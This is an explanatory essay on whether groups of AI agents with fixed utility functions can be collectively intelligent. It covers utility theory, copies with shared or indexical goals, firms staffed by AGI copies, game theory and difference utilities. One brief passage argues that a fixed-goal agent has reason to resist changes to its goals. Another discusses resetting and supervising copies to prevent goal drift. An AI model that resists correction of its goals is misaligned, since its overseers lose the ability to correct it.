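# Can groups of AI agents with fixed goals become collectively intelligent?

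## What "fixed utility function" and "collective intelligence" mean

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could working separately. Human groups are the best-known example. They can design and build an airliner, which nobody could do alone, starting from nothing. *Small steps for mankind*, a paper that models how culture emerges, reports that some researchers think people owe their unusual intelligence more to culture that builds up over generations than to individual brains.

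The people in these groups also change what they want. An apprentice takes a job for the wages and ends up caring about the craft, and a recruit comes to value the regiment for its own sake. Much of the theory of artificial intelligence instead describes agents that maximise one unchanging measure of success. The purest case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI can learn anything learnable about its surroundings, but it always pursues whatever reward function it faces.

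People disagree about whether a group of agents with fixed goals could do what human groups do. Some think shifting preferences hold groups together, because members grow into their roles and come to care about one another. Others think that what shifts in such cases is mostly belief, skill and habit, all of which an agent with fixed goals can revise. The two sides often mean different things by "goal", so much of the disagreement depends on how the word is defined.

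### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) writes it as *u*: *X* → ℝ, a map from the set of alternatives to the real numbers. An agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Under uncertainty, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results.

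Suppose an agent is responsible for protecting a valley during an outbreak. Its utility function assigns 10 if everyone stays well, 6 if half the people do, and 0 if nobody does. It can send vaccine over a mountain pass, with a 70% chance of protecting everyone and a 30% chance of losing the load and protecting nobody. Or it can send a smaller load by the coast road, which will certainly protect half. Using the pass is a lottery with two outcomes, and its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Using the coast road has a utility of 6, so the agent chooses the pass.

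The scale of the numbers is arbitrary. Doubling all three and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5, and the agent still chooses the pass, which now has an expected utility of 19 against 17 for the coast road. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that under expected utility, two sets of numbers express the same preferences only if you can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant (a "positive affine transformation"). The relative spacing of the numbers does matter. If the middle outcome rises from 6 to 8, the order of the three stays the same, but the agent becomes more cautious and takes the coast road, so it has a different utility function.

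Not every pattern of choice fits a utility function. The forum post *Crystal Healing* notes that the classical model assumes complete preferences, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, and that real agents often don't meet this assumption. Choices must also not form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes this requirement precise by stating that choices made within a budget are consistent with maximising some utility function if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, and that portfolio choices under uncertainty must pass a stronger test to count as maximising expected utility. These conditions apply to behaviour, so an agent can meet them without storing utility values internally.

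### What stays fixed and what may change

A *fixed* utility function does not change in response to learning, argument or social pressure. The agent's beliefs, skills and plans can still change, and so can many of the things people would ordinarily call its goals. These are instrumental goals, which the agent wants only as a means to its terminal goals, the things it wants for their own sake.

The agent in the valley has spent a year buying trucks, learning to keep vaccine cold and befriending the people who clear snow from the pass when a laboratory reports that the illness comes from arsenic in the wells and was never infectious. The agent sells the trucks, studies geology and starts drilling. An onlooker would see an agent with new interests, new skills and new friends, but its utility function still gives people staying well a score of 10. Only its beliefs about how to keep them well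 have changed. Keeping the trucks running was an instrumental goal, so the agent dropped it when it no longer served that purpose.

If the agent had instead grown attached to the trucks and kept driving them after reading the report, knowing that the trips helped nobody, that would be preference change, a change in terminal goals. The difference shows in the agent's behaviour only when driving the trucks no longer improves health. A rough check is whether the agent would return to its old behaviour if it got its old beliefs back. It would if it had only learned a fact, but it might not if its terminal goals had changed.

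A fixed utility function can be unselfish, since it can give high numbers to outcomes in which others do well. It can also favor different states of the world at different times. For example, an agent can want villagers to get what they ask for, and keep that goal for decades while their requests change every year. The definition rules out a change in what the agent itself wants. Such an agent would usually have reason to resist that change, because a later self with other goals would do less to achieve its present ones.

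### Measuring a group against its members

Some definitions of collective intelligence are stricter than others. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, a survey for computer scientists, defines it loosely as a group's capability to act collectively in a seemingly intelligent way. Psychologists often define it as "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks", a definition that *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* takes from Woolley and colleagues. Woolley's team gave groups a range of tasks, including inventing uses for a brick, solving abstract puzzles and planning a shopping trip, and extracted a single factor, *c*, by analogy with the general factor in individual intelligence tests. The evidence for such a factor is mixed. *High-performing teams* cites one review that found it only in well-structured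 tasks, such as logic puzzles, and a meta-analysis that found a modest correlation of 0.26 between the factor and group performance.

A group could score well on *c*, which compares groups with one another, and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* addresses this by distinguishing weak synergy, where a team beats the average of its members, from strong synergy, where it beats its best member. In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) asked whether a group of artificial agents could be significantly more intelligent than its most intelligent member, and whether members could get in each other's way and make the group less intelligent.

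A group with strong synergy can still solve fewer problems than its members would solve between them working alone. Suppose three agents working alone solve 60, 50 and 40 of the same hundred problems. They don't all fail on the same ones, so between them they solve 75. If they confer and solve 70, they beat their average (50) and their best member (60), but solve five fewer than they would by pooling their separate answers. Pooling does require some way to recognise a right answer. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* uses this stricter baseline in its general definition of synergy, which requires interacting members to outperform a simple combination of their standalone efforts.

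This is the most important comparison for artificial agents because they are easy to copy. Among exact copies, the best member and the average member have the same ability, so weak and strong synergy are the same. Copies can beat that standard without communicating. If one copy has a 30% chance of solving a problem, five independent attempts have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of producing at least one solution. This gain is useful, but it comes only from repeated attempts. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* similarly distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", which combines independent judgements, often by averaging, from what groups achieve when their members interact.

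### Three tests of a rich form

A group can do better than its members would separately while still doing something fairly simple, such as splitting a long list. People admire research fields and cities for something richer, and three tests capture much of it.

The members coordinate, which means each fits its actions to what the others are doing. This helps them avoid duplicating work or blocking each other, and lets them manage tasks that need several actions at once. Two agents must coordinate to carry a table through a doorway, but they barely need to when sweeping separate rooms.

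The agents also specialise, meaning they develop lasting differences in what they do or know. A thousand copies reading a thousand pages are only working in parallel, because any two could swap pages without making the group worse. Members have specialised if swapping two of them makes the group worse until they relearn their jobs. Halmes treats specialisation as an important contributor to a group's intelligence, separate from adding members or improving how they vote. Specialisation also makes the usual terms harder to apply. Casadei describes a "collective" as a group of largely homogeneous individuals and reserves "composite" for a whole made of different parts with specific functions. A group of copies that divides its labour starts as a collective and becomes more like a composite.

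Finally, the group accumulates knowledge that outlasts any one task. Researchers who study human culture have worked on this most. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* recounts the psychologist Michael Tomasello's argument that many animals learn from each other but only humans "accumulate modifications over time", with one person inventing a crude version of a tool and later users improving it. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* calculates how likely an individual of average brain size would be to reach the population's average level of useful knowledge without learning from others. If the chance is very small, the population holds knowledge that its members could not have produced on their own.

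A lifetime is an awkward unit for software, and a fixed budget of computation would be a better one. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI system's memory can be copied without loss, so storage is not an obstacle. But an archive that nobody improves on would not count as collective intelligence, because later members have to build on what earlier ones left.

### Copies, indexical goals and different goals

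The phrase "agents with the same fixed goal" is ambiguous. Suppose agents A and B are exact copies, and there is one spare battery. If their goal is that the people of the valley stay well, the goal is impersonal, meaning that it doesn't refer to the agent that holds it. A and B assign the same utility to any given outcome, and both want the battery to go wherever it will do the most good, even if the other copy gets it.

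If both copies now have the goal "that I have batteries", their code is still identical, but A gives 1 to the outcome in which A has the battery and 0 to the outcome in which B has it, and B does the reverse. Such a goal is indexical, because "I" refers to whichever copy has the goal. Copies with an impersonal goal have *u*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = *u*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) for every outcome *x*, whereas copies with an indexical goal apply the same formula to different inputs, what A gets and what B gets, and so disagree about which outcomes are better.

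Agents can also have different goals from the start. For example, one might look after the valley's people and another its forest. They may clash over land, or both may want the river clean for unrelated reasons.

A theory of groups has to treat these cases differently. Copies with one impersonal goal have nothing to bargain over, although they can still fail to coordinate if they have seen different evidence. Copies with indexical goals have a conflict of interest, but each knows a great deal about how the other reasons. Agents with different goals may have conflicting interests and also know little about each other's reasoning. Genewein and colleagues sketch one possible future in which vast numbers of nearly identical systems constantly share knowledge and cooperate to an extreme degree. Similar design would make the sharing easier, but the cooperation depends on whether the systems' goal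 is impersonal, which similar design alone does not determine.

### Where language models fit

Nobody has shown that current language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, have fixed utility functions, but they do have preferences of some kind. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models shared many preferences, including a dislike of tedious work. More capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

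Another test found less coherence. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 did this across all seven versions in 41.3% of cases, and in 58.6% when it could reason first. A smaller model in the same family reached 74.3% with reasoning. The measure is strict, since one small dip fails the whole series. Still, Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size within that family, which seems to conflict with the trend in Wang's data. Both results may well be right, because one team measured stated choices between outcomes and the other measured choices of actual work.

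The setting also affects a model's utilities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested how five models weigh outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ordering of categories stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A utility function whose trade-off rates depend on the writing task is not fixed in the sense defined above, even if its rough order is stable.

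It is also unclear whether these rankings work as goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94% of their held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The models did write worse when the prize would fund something harmful, so they were not simply ignoring the prize, though they may not have believed in the sponsor.

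Training can also change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models ranked risky investments consistently, although adding a clearly worse third option could shift how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. They then used fine-tuning (further training on a chosen objective) to give one open model whatever appetite for risk they had picked in advance.

Theory about agents with fixed utility functions and experiments on language models therefore answer different questions. A theorem proves what a group could achieve if its members had such functions, and the proof doesn't depend on data from language models. An experiment shows how particular models behaved under particular instructions. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports teams of models that matched or beat their average member but fell short of their best one. Fixed goals are only one possible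 explanation for this result, and the models may not have had them.

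## Copies that share one goal

People who want help usually have to hire someone, then pay again to check that they are getting that help. A software agent can instead run a second copy of itself for the price of the computing power, and if its goal is impersonal, the copy pursues exactly the same outcomes.

According to the argument from self-copying, a new copy needs no training because it has all the original's skills. It also ranks outcomes the same way, so it has nothing to gain by hiding what it knows, doing less than it could or holding out for a larger share. Human groups put a lot of effort into preventing such behaviour, and the effort per member rises as they grow. A group of copies could avoid most of that effort, and so grow much larger before adding members stops being worthwhile.

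Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied an early version of this argument to software emulations of human brains. Shulman expected evolutionary pressures to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

### Firms made of copies

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) applies the argument to companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means software that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. In many industries, large firms have an advantage because they spread their fixed costs over more output. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might work at cross purposes, and a hundred form 4,950.

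Dai argued that if every worker in a firm were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wants, the firm would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values. These include monitoring, auditing and the principal–agent problem, in which someone hired to act for another person serves their own interests.

Trade between firms has similar costs. Suppose a steelmaker with a monopoly makes beams for 10 each and sells them for 16. One more beam would be worth 13 to a bridge builder, so it doesn't buy, and the two firms miss a joint gain of 3. The steelmaker would be willing to sell that beam for 12, but if it set each customer's price by what a beam was worth to them, customers would understate that value. If copies of one AGI ran both firms, the bridge builder could report the beam's true value, because neither side would gain from a lie.

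This works even if the copies have no explicit utility functions, as long as they are loyal to the same person. The goal "that this particular woman gets what she wants" is impersonal in that it refers to her and not to the copy that holds it. Considering only efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher summarising the post for a newsletter, found the argument compelling but thought other problems would remain, because copies in different places know different things and passing that knowledge on takes effort. When Shah had worked in large companies, his aims didn't conflict with theirs, but he found the company's plan too big and complicated to understand. Dai replied that a firm with loyal workers could run its divisions almost as separate companies and intervene only where joint action was worthwhile. Shah came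 to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly, and Dai could not find where Hanson had explained why.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that even if developers train only one AGI, they will have strong reasons to run many copies of it, and to let the copies communicate if their work produces new knowledge. He compares the result to humanity as chimpanzees might see it, because humans took over the world through millions of people sharing a culture, not through any one person's intelligence. A collective can also redesign the way its members communicate, which a single mind can't easily do with its own parts. But Ngo expects a collective with this flexibility to be less intelligent than a single larger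 mind, since a human with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together.

The members of Ngo's collectives don't need to share a goal and may cooperate because it suits each of them, so the case for copying AGIs is broader than Dai's argument that copies with one goal would work together well. In the comments under his post, Ngo also doubted that coordination costs would decide which AGIs did best, because differences in their intelligence would probably matter more. He added that people would resist handing an economy to copies loyal to one person, which amounts to making that person a dictator. This objection is political, and the copies might still work together as well as Dai supposed.

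The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes such a company in more detail. The company copies its best engineer thousands of times, along with whole teams known to work well together. Copies of the chief executive replace the middle managers, review the code and answer the customers. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that firms exist because organising work internally can cost less than buying it on the market. By that reasoning, firms should grow if copies make internal work even cheaper.

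But Patel doesn't expect one firm to absorb everything. A planner with no outside check can drift away from what customers want, so profits and losses have to correct it. He also thinks one principal–agent problem would get worse, the one between a workforce that knows everything and shareholders who know almost nothing. Patel is 25% confident in the whole picture.

The best evidence against these forecasts comes from groups that already exist. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson observes that successful species and organisations often achieve shared values and loyalty on a small scale, but much less so on a large scale. However, unlike exact copies, members of a family or a company start out different from one another. Whether large groups of copies can maintain shared values and loyalty depends on what kind of goal they have and how long they keep it.

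### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Copies of an agent don't share a goal if that goal is indexical, meaning it refers to whichever agent holds it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the example of emulated humans, whose copies could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how much this matters. Suppose that A and B, the two copies in the valley, can each either work on a shared charger (cooperate) or slip away to fill its own batteries (defect). The table gives the number of batteries A ends up with, then B's number, then the total.

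| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

If each copy wants batteries for itself, A does better by defecting whatever B does, so defection "dominates" cooperation. A gets 5 batteries instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get one battery each, when they could have had three each by cooperating.

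If A and B both want the total to be as large as possible, the same payoffs make cooperation the dominant choice instead of defection. A's cooperation raises the total from 5 to 6 when B cooperates, and from 2 to 5 when B defects. A therefore doesn't need to trust B, bargain with it or guess what it will do.

Copies can cooperate without being completely impartial. In *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, Almeida (1999) studies players who give a weight *w* to the other player's payoff and the rest to their own. If B cooperates, A values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5(1 − *w*), so it cooperates when *w* is above 0.4. If B defects, A values cooperation at 5*w* and defection at 1, so it cooperates when *w* is above 0.2. Copies that give each other's payoffs more than 40% of the weight will therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

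Impartial copies don't always have a single best choice, though. If a lone defector gets 7 batteries instead of 5, one defector and one cooperator produce a total of 7, which beats the 6 from mutual cooperation. Each copy now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Almeida shows that impartial players can go wrong in games like this because they have no way to decide which one should defect. He finds a related problem when two impartial players share a game with a selfish third. In his example the selfish player defects, and the other two then get 4 each if both defect but only 3 each if both cooperate. Two egoists would defect and get 4 each without needing to coordinate, but the impartial pair have to match each other's choices. The copies in these cases have no conflict of interest, but they still need a way to pick a plan, and identical agents may find it hard to take different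 roles ("How identical agents come to specialise").

### Whether an exact copy should cooperate anyway

Some philosophers think copies can escape the dilemma even with indexical goals. In *Can You Control the Past?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away and show both the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Because they run the same program on the same inputs, both will do the same thing, down to the sentences they write on their whiteboards.

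In the battery game, this rules out the two outcomes in which the copies act differently. A can expect 3 batteries if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it seems to do better by cooperating, even if it doesn't care about B. Carlsmith takes such cases to show that causal decision theory is wrong. Under that theory, an agent should choose the action that causes the best expected results. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken, so A's choice counts as evidence about B's.

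The philosopher Lewis (1979) gives the classic defence of the causal side in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a visible thousand dollars or leave it, and you receive a million if and only if someone has predicted that you will leave it. Lewis argues that the other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, since what a replica of you does is good evidence of what you will do. He accepts that people who decline to betray a like-minded partner will probably not be betrayed. Even so, he would betray the partner, however alike the two were and however certain he was that they would decide alike, because his choice has no effect on his partner's and betrayal leaves him a thousand dollars richer than he would otherwise have been. In the battery game, A's choice likewise has no effect on its partner's, so A gets one or two more batteries by defecting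 than it would have by cooperating.

The two theories can disagree even if the copies are imperfect. With payoffs of a thousand dollars and a million, Lewis calculates that the theories disagree once the agent thinks its replica's choice matches its own more than 50.05% of the time. The battery game requires a closer match. If B matches A with probability *p*, the evidential value of cooperating is 3*p* and the value of defecting is *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating has the higher value only when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies that have spent a year on different jobs might not match that often.

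The dispute remains open. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if the program is going to defect, its cooperation was never possible, so any claim about what would have followed from it is empty. The essay cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31% favoured taking the thousand in Newcomb's problem and 21% favoured leaving it, with most of the rest giving no firm view. More recently, Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends the causal theory against newer objections that also rely on determinism. The dispute doesn't affect copies that want the largest total, because cooperation dominates for them and both theories recommend it.

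### What a shared goal leaves unsolved

The battery game is unusually easy in one respect, because both copies can see the whole table. Members of a real group see different things, which causes trouble even when they all want the same things. Economists call such a group a team. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose teams as a particularly simple starting point for a scientific study of organisations. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different things and may act on different information. Team theory is about who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules they should then follow.

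Suppose A watches the mountain pass and B the coast road, and each has a truck of vaccine. Each road is clear on half of days, independently of the other. The first delivery of the day earns 10 points, a second earns nothing, and every trip loses 4 points. With a radio, the copies would send exactly one truck whenever at least one road was clear. That happens on three days in four, so they would average 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points a day. Without a radio, the best they can do is for each to drive whenever its own road is clear. On a quarter of days both drive and the second trip is wasted, for a gain of 2, and on half of days only one drives, for a gain of 6, so they average 3.5 points a day.

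The copies lose 1 a day even though neither is selfish or makes a mistake. They should buy a radio only if it costs less than that. This is one way that agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly, and it is the sort of loss Shah had in mind.

Finding the best rules gets much harder when agents must make a series of decisions. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that act together over a limited number of steps. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action based on everything it has observed so far. Together, the actions determine what happens next and the group's reward. A planner knows how the environment works and writes a rule for each agent in advance. The problem is to decide whether any set of rules earns at least a given reward on average.

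If a single agent can see the full state of the world, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents that see different things, Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No method can always find the best plan quickly, and on the hardest cases any method will probably need doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, an exponential such as 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while a double exponential such as 2 to the power of 1,024 has 309 digits.

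Numbers like that come from counting possible plans. An agent that receives one of two signals at each of ten steps may have any of 1,024 histories by the end. If it has two possible actions, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 ways to plan what it does after each history. A lone agent can avoid searching through them all by working out what to do from its current beliefs. Two agents, A and B, can't do this separately, because A's best action depends on what B will do, and B will act on things that A hasn't seen.

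The proof uses a puzzle about filling a grid with tiles so that every tile fits its neighbours. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its square, and the group loses a point if the two answers break the rules, for instance by putting clashing tiles side by side. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they both store the same complete solution. The grid may be enormous, since twenty binary digits are enough to specify one with about a trillion squares.

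This result still holds when the agents are copies of one another. They already share one reward, and a single planner writes all their rules, so there is no disagreement for copying to remove. But the theorem applies only to finding the best plan in the worst case. Many practical problems are easier, and a group can do well with a plan that is good but not optimal.

Communication helps too. If the copies could share every observation instantly and effortlessly, they would face only the single agent's problem. Patel expects them to come close to this by exchanging their internal representations directly, with almost no misunderstanding. Even then, if each of a thousand copies read everything the other 999 saw, the group would have to process 999,000 reports for every round of observations, so a large group would still have to decide who needs to know what. Dai's argument therefore holds best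 for problems that come from conflicting interests, and Shah was right that a shared goal doesn't remove the others.

### Whether copies keep the same goal

Copies start out with the same goal, and the benefits of sharing it last only as long as they all keep it. Hardware faults are a minor threat to this. Finnveden and colleagues explain that a computer can store the same data several times and go by the majority, so that the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of stored versions. If each version of a bit has a 1% chance of damage, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by repeating each part on different machines and keeping the most common answer. This works when errors are independent, but a fire in a data centre could damage every version there at once, so a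 careful owner would also keep versions in several places.

Learning is the more serious threat, because it can change an agent even when nothing has malfunctioned. If an agent stores its goal separately from the rest of its thinking, say as an explicit utility function, it can learn new facts without altering the goal. Human values don't seem to work like that. Finnveden and colleagues describe them as spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AGI's values are too, new experience might sometimes change what it wants. A goal can also change because the concepts in it change. Suppose the copies want the people of the valley to stay well, and those working in the clinic come to count loneliness as an illness. The copies working on the roads don't, so the two groups disagree about where to send the trucks, even though their goal is still worded the same way.

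Such a change damages cooperation only if it happens to some copies but not others. If every copy came to count loneliness, the group would have moved away from its original goal, but its members would have nothing new to fight over. An owner who wants the original goal to survive would worry about both cases.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. An institution could often reset its copies to a thoroughly tested version. It could restart the original version for important decisions, and use copies that have learned little to supervise those that have learned a lot. A majority vote among copies with slightly different experience would cancel out random shifts, but not a shift that most of them share, and copies are prone to shared errors ("Experiments with groups of language-model agents"). The institution could also have every copy defer to one central interpretation of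 the goal, much as Dai's workers defer to their chief executive. Copies that were unsure about loneliness would then ask before they sent the trucks, but an error in the central interpretation would spread to all of them.

These measures limit what the group can learn. An agent that returns to an earlier state every night can't build up the experience that some jobs need, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that constant resets are incompatible with competent work. For long jobs, they would rely on supervision and repeated testing instead. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal sources of drift almost entirely if it wanted to. They assume that AGI exists and that someone has solved the problem of giving it a chosen goal, so their estimate doesn't apply to present systems.

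Trhlik and colleagues found that the trade-offs they measured in language models varied with the kind of text a model was writing. If the same holds for other kinds of work, two copies of a current model with different jobs could weigh the same outcomes differently before either has learned anything. Resetting them wouldn't help, because the difference would return when they resumed their jobs.

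## Giving each agent an objective that serves the group

An agent can share a group's goal without knowing how much its own work contributes to it. If a thousand copies all want the people of the valley to stay well, and ten fewer people fall ill this week, no copy can easily tell whether it helped. A designer might get better results by giving each agent a narrower objective, as long as pursuing it also serves the group.

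Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this design problem COllective INtelligence, or COIN. They consider large groups of agents with little or no central control. Each agent uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. A world utility, *G*, rates the performance of the whole group. The designer must take *G* as given and choose each agent's private utility, the measure that the agent learns to maximise, so that *G* is high.

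Economists usually take people's wants as given and ask what a market will do. A government can discourage driving with a toll, but it can't replace the goals drivers already have. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) treats tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal altogether, which a software designer can do. The designer also doesn't need auctions or similar mechanisms that get people to be honest about what they want. Nobody has to plan every agent's actions in advance, which is intractable in the worst case ("Copies that share one goal").

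The same paper uses Braess's paradox to show how agents that look after only themselves can all end up worse off. Two routes join two towns, and each consists of a narrow road and a wide one. A narrow road costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it, while a wide road costs 50 plus that number. If six drivers split evenly, each has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83. A new low-cost link then lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The drivers settle with two on each of the three possible routes, which raises everyone's cost to 92, and no driver can reduce it by switching alone.

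### Factored and learnable utilities

An agent's private utility is *factored* if a change in that agent's own move raises it exactly when the change raises *G*. In symbols, agent *i*'s private utility *g*<sub>i</sub> is factored if *g*<sub>i</sub>(*z*′) > *g*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) exactly when *G*(*z*′) > *G*(*z*), where *z* and *z*′ each list the moves of all the agents and are any two such lists that differ only in agent *i*'s move.

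If the private utilities add up to *G*, a change that helps every agent also helps the group, but the agents may still not make it. Wolpert and Tumer point out that rush-hour traffic meets this condition if *G* is the sum of the drivers' own utilities. The roads still jam because each driver chooses alone and has no incentive to make the change that would help if everyone made it.

Factored utilities give a stronger guarantee. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its move. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) shows that the Nash equilibria of a factored system are exactly the points where no single agent's change can raise *G*. The group can still get stuck if improvement requires several agents to change at once, as when two people have to lift a table together.

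A utility also has to be *learnable*, meaning that the agent can detect the effect of its own move among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer measure this as how much the utility changes, on average, when the agent changes its move, divided by how much it changes when the others change theirs.

The simplest factored choice is to give every agent *G* itself, which is called a team game. This works in small groups, but in large ones *G* is hard to learn from. Suppose an agent's better move adds one point to *G* each round, while each of 100 other agents adds or subtracts a point at random. Together, the others typically change *G* by about 10 points, the square root of 100. The agent has to average over about 100 rounds to shrink that noise to the size of its own effect. With 10,000 other agents, it needs about 10,000 rounds, and by then the others have probably changed their behavior, so its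 early data are out of date.

The most learnable utility would depend only on the agent's own move, but such a utility usually can't be factored. If two agents choose numbers *x* and *y*, and *G* is *x* times *y*, raising *x* increases *G* when *y* is positive and decreases it when *y* is negative. A utility that ignores *y* can't be right in both cases. The designer therefore has to look for a factored utility with as little noise as possible.

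### The difference utility

One way to do this is to subtract from *G* a quantity *F* that depends only on what the other agents do. The result is a *difference utility*:

*D*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *F*(*z*<sub>−i</sub>)

Here *z*<sub>−i</sub> means the moves of everyone except agent *i*. If agent *i* changes its move and the others keep theirs, *F* is the same before and after, so it cancels:

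*D*<sub>i</sub>(*z*′) − *D*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) = *G*(*z*′) − *G*(*z*)

The agent's utility changes by exactly as much as *G* does. This makes every difference utility factored, whatever *F* is, so the designer can choose *F* purely to reduce noise.

Wolpert and Tumer's main choice sets *F* to the value that *G* would have if the agent's move were a null one, such as staying at home. They call the result the *Wonderful Life* utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have been like without him:

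*WLU*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*<sub>−i</sub>, null)

The designer can calculate it using only the formula for *G* and a record of what the agents did, without rerunning events with the agent removed.

Suppose three agents can each work at one of two sites. The first is worth 10 and the second 3, and a site's value counts once toward *G* if one or more agents work there. All three agents start at the first site, so *G* is 10. The table shows what one agent would receive by staying or moving under each of three private utilities.

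| Private utility | Stay at first site | Move to second site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the site's value | 3.33 | 3 | all stay, *G* = 10 |
| *G* itself | 10 | 13 | one moves, *G* = 13 |
| Wonderful Life utility | 0 | 3 | one moves, *G* = 13 |

Equal shares add up to *G*, but they aren't factored, because an agent that moves to the second site loses 0.33 while the group gains 3. A single agent placed at the second site would go back. With the Wonderful Life utility, an agent at the first site gets 0 because the other two would cover the site without it. If it moves, it adds 3 to *G* and gets 3. Neither of the remaining agents can then improve its score by moving. If all three moved at once, though, *G* would drop to 3, so identical agents need some way to act differently ("How identical agents come to specialise").

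With only three agents, *G* works just as well. But suppose there are a hundred other valleys, each with three agents and two sites, and *G* adds up the value of every covered site in all the valleys. An agent rewarded with *G* then has its reward change whenever an agent in another valley moves. Under the Wonderful Life utility, the other valleys add the same amount to both terms, which cancels out, so the agent still gets 0 for staying and 3 for moving.

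Drivers can avoid Braess's paradox by using the same calculation. A driver who takes the new link has a travel time of 92 but adds 153 to the drivers' combined travel time, because the extra car slows traffic on both narrow roads. On one of the old routes, the same driver would add only 125. Drivers who tried to minimise what they added to the total would leave the link one by one until nobody used it, and each driver's travel time would return to 83.

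Other choices of *F* can reduce noise further. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, state that under fairly mild approximations the most learnable difference utility subtracts the average of *G* over the agent's possible moves, with the others' moves held fixed. They call this the *Aristocrat* utility. If an agent in the three-agent example was equally likely to stay or move, the average would be 11.5, so the agent would get −1.5 for staying and 1.5 for moving. But the agent needs to know how likely it is to make each move, and Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, note that adopting the new utility changes those probabilities, a problem the Wonderful Life utility avoids.

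### Early tests

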